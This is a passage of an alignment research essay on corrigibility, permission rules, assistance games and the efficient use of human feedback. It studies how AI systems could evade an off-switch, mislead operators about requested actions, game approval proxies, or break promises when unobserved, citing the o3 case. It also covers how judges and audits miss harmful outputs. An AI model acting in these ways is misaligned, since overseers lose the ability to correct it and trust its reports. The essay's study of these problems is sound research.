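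*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) holds, as its title indicates, that uncertainty alone is not enough. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank another so completely that no gain in the second makes up for any loss in the first. If keeping precious files outranked saving disk space in this way, the system would ask every time, much as if it were following a rule. Raising its confidence from 0.9 to 0.999 would make no difference, because any remaining chance of a bad deletion would be decisive.

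### Asking because a rule requires it

So far, the agent has asked only when it expects to gain by asking. A designer can instead make some questions mandatory, for example by forbidding the agent to delete a folder without permission or after a refusal. The agent then has to ask however sure it is. If it is 99.9% sure that it should delete a folder but is wrong, it still asks, the operator says no, and it leaves the folder alone.

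For the off-switch game, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate utility functions for deference and for its task, and ranks deference higher, so success at the task can't compensate for disabling the switch. It counts the switch as working only if the agent ends up off whenever it waits and the human chooses "off". *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this guarantee doesn't require uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an arbitrary goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. It also notes that the original off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to maximise the human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure.

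Of all the replies, this one does best against a confident, mistaken system, but it relies more on other parts of the system. The agent has to recognise when it is about to delete something. If it "archives" the folder to a disk that is wiped every night, it may never apply the rule. It must also have no reason to get around the rule, as Carey's robot got around its button. Carey therefore asks for a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to damage this module and a small incentive to keep it, even when the prior or the reward model is wrong. Carey thought such a design feasible but didn't supply one. The agent must also describe honestly what it is asking to do. *Corrigibility Transformation* ensures that the agent obeys a shutdown request, but relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to make one. An agent could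 ask permission as the rule requires and still mislead the operator by calling the folder "some temporary files".

Mandatory questions also use up the operator's attention. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. If the operator refused at that rate, asking 1,000 mandatory questions about folders, one of them precious, would mean losing 100 to prevent an average loss of 2.5. The rule therefore makes most sense for a short list of acts that are hard to reverse, while the system uses value of information to decide whether to ask about menus and badges. *The Oversight Game* studies how to allocate limited oversight without trying to infer the human's reward function.

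Today's models don't have ranked utility functions that a designer can edit, so a rule would have to come from training or from software around the model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could plausibly make deference a stable trait. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith also looks to motives of this kind, which concern what the system will and won't do more than which outcomes it values. Whether a trained rule would survive is an empirical question. The late version of o3 kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and usually broke it otherwise, which is a reason to doubt that good behaviour in training shows that a model has adopted the rule.

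### Learning while acting

In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues made a different case for assistance games by comparing them with systems that first learn a reward function and then maximise it. Such a system cannot use further answers once it starts maximising. An assistant that learns and acts in a single process can put off a question until it matters and meanwhile do work that is useful whatever the answer is. The conference agent, for example, could invite speakers while it waits to hear about the rooms.

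*AssistanceZero* (2025) tries to make this practical at a larger scale. It argues that assistance games avoid drawbacks of training on human ratings, including the incentive to deceive, because the assistant shares the user's reward and accounts for its own uncertainty about that reward. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. It measures regret against the best joint strategy in hindsight for a reward the human and assistant share, so its results don't cover an assistant whose reward function is wrong.

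Suppose both kinds of system have wrongly concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that the operator doesn't mind losing folders of a certain type. Both delete the first one without asking, and the operator protests. The system that learned its reward first keeps deleting, because its estimate is fixed. If the assistant assumes that 1% of protests are mistaken, its confidence falls to 91%. Asking about the next folder is now worth about 4.4, far more than 0.1, so it asks. The assistant loses one folder, while the other system may lose them all. This is a large advantage when the first mistake is survivable. Carey's robot with the sign error would not improve after a protest, because a protest can only change its belief about θ, and it prefers the risky act for either value.

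## What does a focus on active learning gain and cost alignment research?

An assistant that keeps learning while it acts needs its operator to keep answering questions, so the operator's time stays scarce for as long as the assistant runs. Some alignment researchers therefore treat the efficient use of answers as a central problem. Others think the same research effort and hours of human judgement would do more good elsewhere.

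### Feedback that nobody can reuse

In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano made an early case for focusing on active learning. One set of labelled photographs can train any number of image classifiers, because the right label doesn't depend on which classifier is learning. But people who score a question-answering system's answers have to keep scoring, because the next system will give different answers, and so will the same system once it has improved.

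People could instead write answers for the system to imitate, and anyone could reuse those. But imitation treats every answer except the human's as worthless, however good. Christiano points out that such a system won't learn to admit when it doesn't know something every human knows, or to outperform its teachers at tasks that are easy for it.

Christiano expects cheaper human feedback to help both the safety of deployed systems and safety research. He thinks methods that involve people more tend to be safer, and that they become more competitive as human involvement gets cheaper. His 2016 project proposal, reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (2016), adds that human control becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI becomes more capable. The expense of human feedback also delays experiments. For example, training a system to explain its own behaviour requires people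 to judge the explanations it actually produces, which may look nothing like a human's.

A focus on active learning is also attractive because mainstream machine learning already studies much of the problem. Christiano lists three techniques: active learning, semi-supervised learning, and training what is now called a reward model. He expected safety researchers to approach the problem differently, because they would have plenty of ordinary labelled data but few judgements of the system's current behaviour.

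He was right about the amount of human labour required. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a training run with 512 prompts per batch, eight responses per prompt and 100,000 batches, which needs about 400 million scores. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 570 working years. Melo and colleagues' saving of a third would still leave 380 years. A reward model makes such a run possible, because people only have to label enough cases to train it. Active learning can choose those cases, but this is far from routine. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) says that nobody had contested the use of random pairs since 2017. That claim overlooks several studies, but it probably describes common practice.

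### Is alignment a problem of statistics?

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Reward function learning* makes a much larger claim, that friendly AI is essentially "a problem of statistical epistemology", that is, of forming accurate beliefs from limited evidence and knowing how far to trust them. The commenter proposes a system that asks the questions with the highest value of information. Armstrong objects that this system might steer people into accepting something dreadful, such as a lobotomy followed by permanent drugged pleasure.

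The commenter replies that the system's behavior depends on how likely it thinks it is that people want this. If it thinks the chance is tiny, it won't do it. If it is unsure, asking is very valuable, so it asks, and people say no. If it is almost certain they do, it sees no need to ask, and "we have lost". The task is therefore to prevent beliefs that are both confident and wildly wrong. The commenter expects the same learning methods to teach a system what people value and what counts as deceiving them.

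This is consistent with the example of the conference agent that assigned a 99.9% probability to the claim that it could delete a folder. But it supports research on calibration and generalisation more than research on acquisition rules. The commenter expects active learning to be easy once a system can generalise accurately from a few labels and estimate when it might be wrong.

Armstrong also doubts that there is a fact about the person's preferences for the system to be calibrated about. A question may reveal a preference, help the person discover one, or create one, and he sees no clean way to separate these effects. The commenter answers that the system doesn't have to predict how people's values will change, as long as it stays open to the changes. This answer seems adequate for changes people arrive at on their own, but less so for changes the system's questions cause.

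John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, worries mainly about problems nobody has thought of. In a discussion included in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, he grants that an AI tool could display the probability that its user will regret asking a question, but says this estimate would leave out those problems. He wants theoretical progress first because researchers can't yet say what kind of thing human values are, or even what input a function representing them would take.

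### Questions the operator can't judge

Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth* describes a person who trains a chess computer without having mastered chess. The person may criticise a move and later realise it was right. Choosing more cleverly which positions to ask about won't make them a better player, and it can worsen the harm from their mistaken feedback.

Suppose the cleaning robot thinks its operator is equally likely to value rooms that are clean or rooms that look clean. The two hypotheses predict the same verdict on nearly every room, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain asks about one where they differ, a room with a mess under the rug. The operator doesn't see the mess and approves. If the robot assumes that 5% of verdicts are mistakes, its belief that only looks matter rises from 50% to 95%. If one room in 100 has a hidden mess, a robot that asked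 about random rooms would be misled this badly only after about 100 verdicts on average.

A better hypothesis class would include the hypothesis that the operator wants clean rooms but can't see under rugs. But this predicts the same verdict on every room as the hypothesis that the operator cares only about how rooms look, so the robot can't tell the two apart by choosing which rooms to ask about. It would have to ask a different kind of question, or lift the rug to show the operator what is under it.

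Wentworth makes a similar point about a classifier trained to recognise koalas. The best predictor of its labels is a model of the process that produced them, including the labellers' mistakes, rather than a model of koalas. John Maxwell suggests training a diverse range of models that all fit the data. This would at least reveal that the labels don't determine a single model, but someone still has to judge the cases on which the models differ.

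Those cases may also be where people's judgements are least reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts who rated AI responses about mental health disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On a factor concerning boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, so less than 9% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses. If the rest were random noise, averaging the ratings of 42 experts would raise the reliability to 0.8. But the paper attributes much of the disagreement to the experts' different frameworks, in which case the average may represent nobody's judgement. A rule that selects queries with unpredictable answers will tend to use the experts' time on this material.

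### Errors that never trigger a question

Even when people can judge the answer, the system needs a way to determine when to query them. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) studied this with two AI judges in place of a system and its operator. Jev, a cheap commercial judge, estimates the probability that a response is harmful. When its confidence is below 93%, a stronger judge decides.

On a human-labelled test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses, so the stronger judge would never have seen them. It never confidently flagged a harmless response. Jev's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 1.4 percentage points, so poor average calibration doesn't explain the misses. Raising the confidence threshold to 99% cut the confident misses from 11.2% of harmful responses to 1.9%, but it increased the share of all responses sent to the stronger judge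 from 19% to 63%.

Lee and colleagues then used Jev's probabilities as the reward for training two language models. According to another AI judge, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs. In most runs, however, this harm became a larger share of the harm that remained, because training removed the harm Jev detected faster than the harm it missed. When the reward was pass or fail instead of a probability, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both runs. A system that queries the operator only when it is unsure may therefore become safer overall while a larger share of its remaining errors falls in cases it never queries.

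### Learning or checking

Random checks can find such errors, but they take many more answers. If a system fails in one case in 1,000, the probability that n random checks all miss it is 0.999ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is lower than that, an auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

checks without a single failure. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours. If one check finds a failure, the auditor needs about 4,700 in total. If the developers then retrain the system to fix it, they have a new system, and the earlier checks don't certify that one.

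In the thoroughness dial example, ten questions were enough for an error rate below one in 1,000, but only if the operator's approval follows a threshold. Random checking takes 3,000 questions without that assumption, and the assumption accounts for nearly all of the difference.

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) compares using labels to certify training data with using them to train a classifier. Its method selects recordings of past behaviour for training simulated robots. It learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips, then uses 200 randomly sampled labels to choose a cutoff. The aim is to guarantee that at most 25% of the selected recordings are unsafe, with at most a 10% risk of issuing a false certificate. The method could give this guarantee on four of 15 tasks, and the robots it trained stayed within their safety limits on 12. When the 200 labels were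 used to train a classifier instead, without the comparisons, the robots were safe on 11.

Using the labels only for learning worked nearly as well as the whole method, but left nothing to support a certificate. The guarantee covers only the recordings, not the trained robot, and when certificates are rare, more than 10% of them can be wrong. The labels came from the benchmark's safety measure, so they contained no human error.

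Questions chosen to help an agent learn can't be used to estimate its failure rate without correcting for how they were chosen. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 deletions and was unsure about 1,000 of them and confident about the other 9,000. The operator checks each doubtful deletion with probability 1/2 and each confident one with probability 1/18, about 500 of each, and finds 50 mistakes among the doubtful ones and one among the confident ones. The failure rate among the checked cases is 5.1%, which overstates the agent's overall failure rate because doubtful cases make up about half of the checks but only a tenth of the deletions.

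Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, correct for this by weighting each checked case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left( f(X_i) + \big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)} \right)$$

Here f is a model's prediction for each case, Y is the operator's verdict, π is the probability that the operator checks the case, and ξ is 1 if the operator checked it and 0 otherwise. If f predicts no mistakes, each of the 50 mistakes found among the doubtful deletions counts twice and the one found among the confident deletions counts 18 times, so the estimate is (50 × 2 + 1 × 18)/10,000, or 1.18%.

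If the model made 100 mistakes among the deletions it was unsure about and 18 among the confident ones, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for 1,000 checks spread evenly. In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, Zrnic and Candès saved over 80% of the labels that classical methods would need. But the advantage depends on the model being less confident where it makes more mistakes. If 108 of the 118 mistakes were among the confident deletions, the standard error would be 0.44 points, worse than with even checking. If the operator never checked confident deletions, no weighting could reveal the mistakes there.

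Even with reweighting, estimates still need many checks when failures are very rare. If 500 checks of confident deletions find no mistakes, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

All of these figures assume that future cases resemble the ones the operator checked. Eliezer Yudkowsky warns in *Magical Categories* that past success gives no statistical guarantee when training problems and real ones come from different sources. Three thousand checks that found no problems in office folders are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it has just gained access to payroll. Active learning has an advantage here because the operator can ask about payroll before the agent acts on it, if someone thinks of the question.

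### Keeping approval as a test

Scott Garrabrant, whose question prompted the experiment with small neural networks, would like to save human approval as a test set rather than optimise against it. In his example, an AI designs rockets to a written specification, and a person reviews the designs until one passes. In a second procedure, the AI also uses an accurate model of the person to optimise for predicted approval before the person reviews the results. Garrabrant is more worried about the second procedure because the search may find designs that win approval without being good.

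If 10% of designs are sound, and the reviewer approves all of those and 5% of the unsound ones, an approved design is sound with probability 0.69. If optimising for approval raises the pass rate of unsound designs to 90%, that probability drops to 0.11. Approval would then be as trustworthy as before only if the optimisation also raised the share of sound designs from 10% to two thirds.

Active learning uses up this kind of evidence because every answer goes into the proxy that the system then maximises. Keeping some answers back reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a proxy that predicts the operator well also predicts the answers the operator hasn't given yet. The other procedure doesn't fully maintain the separation either, since engineers who see a design rejected will revise the specification.

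Developers often keep a separate test, though human judgement may be a small part of it. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper on image generators, uses one automatic score for training and other evaluators for testing. Its human evaluation covered 30 prompts, and the only judge was one of the paper's authors.

### Other uses of the same hours

One alternative is to let AI produce most of the feedback and have people check it. Lee and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests with no new human preference labels and no reward model of their own. Using Jev's probabilities and a helpfulness score, they cut the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. Two people then labelled 200 responses from late in a training run and found ten harmful ones that Jev had passed with high confidence. The judge used for Jev's doubtful cases caught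 none of the ten, and even frontier models caught at most one.

Lee and colleagues made good use of those 200 labels. They chose what to label based on the verdicts of Jev and a second AI judge, and disagreement between the judges helped them find the errors. Active selection can therefore be useful for audits as well as training, although finding errors this way doesn't measure how common they are.

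*SAVeR²* (2026) also trains on an AI grader's scores and has people score responses kept out of training. The human and AI scores agreed closely, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out systematic biases in the grader. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses people and AI together to curate 26 million preference pairs. On one benchmark, its smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, picked the better response 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.5% for an earlier 27-billion-parameter model in the series. Newer underlying models may explain part of the gain. The result supports using AI to extend human labels where people can recognise the better response, which is also where active learning works best.

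Helping the judge addresses the chess problem more directly. An assistant that tells the operator to lift the corner of the rug turns a question they can't answer into one they can. Christiano places similar hopes in π⁺ and in people who answer hard questions by asking smaller ones. However, the assistant may share the system's blind spots. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had missed, compared with about three if their errors had been independent. This is only indirect evidence about assistance, because a classifier gives a verdict, while a good assistant points to something the operator can check.

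People can also spend the hours writing down principles and the reasons for them, as Anthropic does in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. A reason can cover cases that nobody asked about. If an operator writes "don't hide problems from me, because I decide what to do next from what I see", that covers dirt swept under the rug, and also deleted error logs and problems hidden in a folder labelled "temporary files". The explanation also gives a system more to generalise from than the pattern of approvals. But the writer has to think of the principle, and the system can still misapply it, so someone has to check its behaviour.

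In Li and colleagues' experiment, the closest comparison between writing descriptions and answering questions, open-ended questions worked at least as well as written descriptions. A description typed in five minutes is a poor stand-in for a document that a company drafts and revises at length. Still, the result suggests using questions to draw out principles that people wouldn't think to write down.
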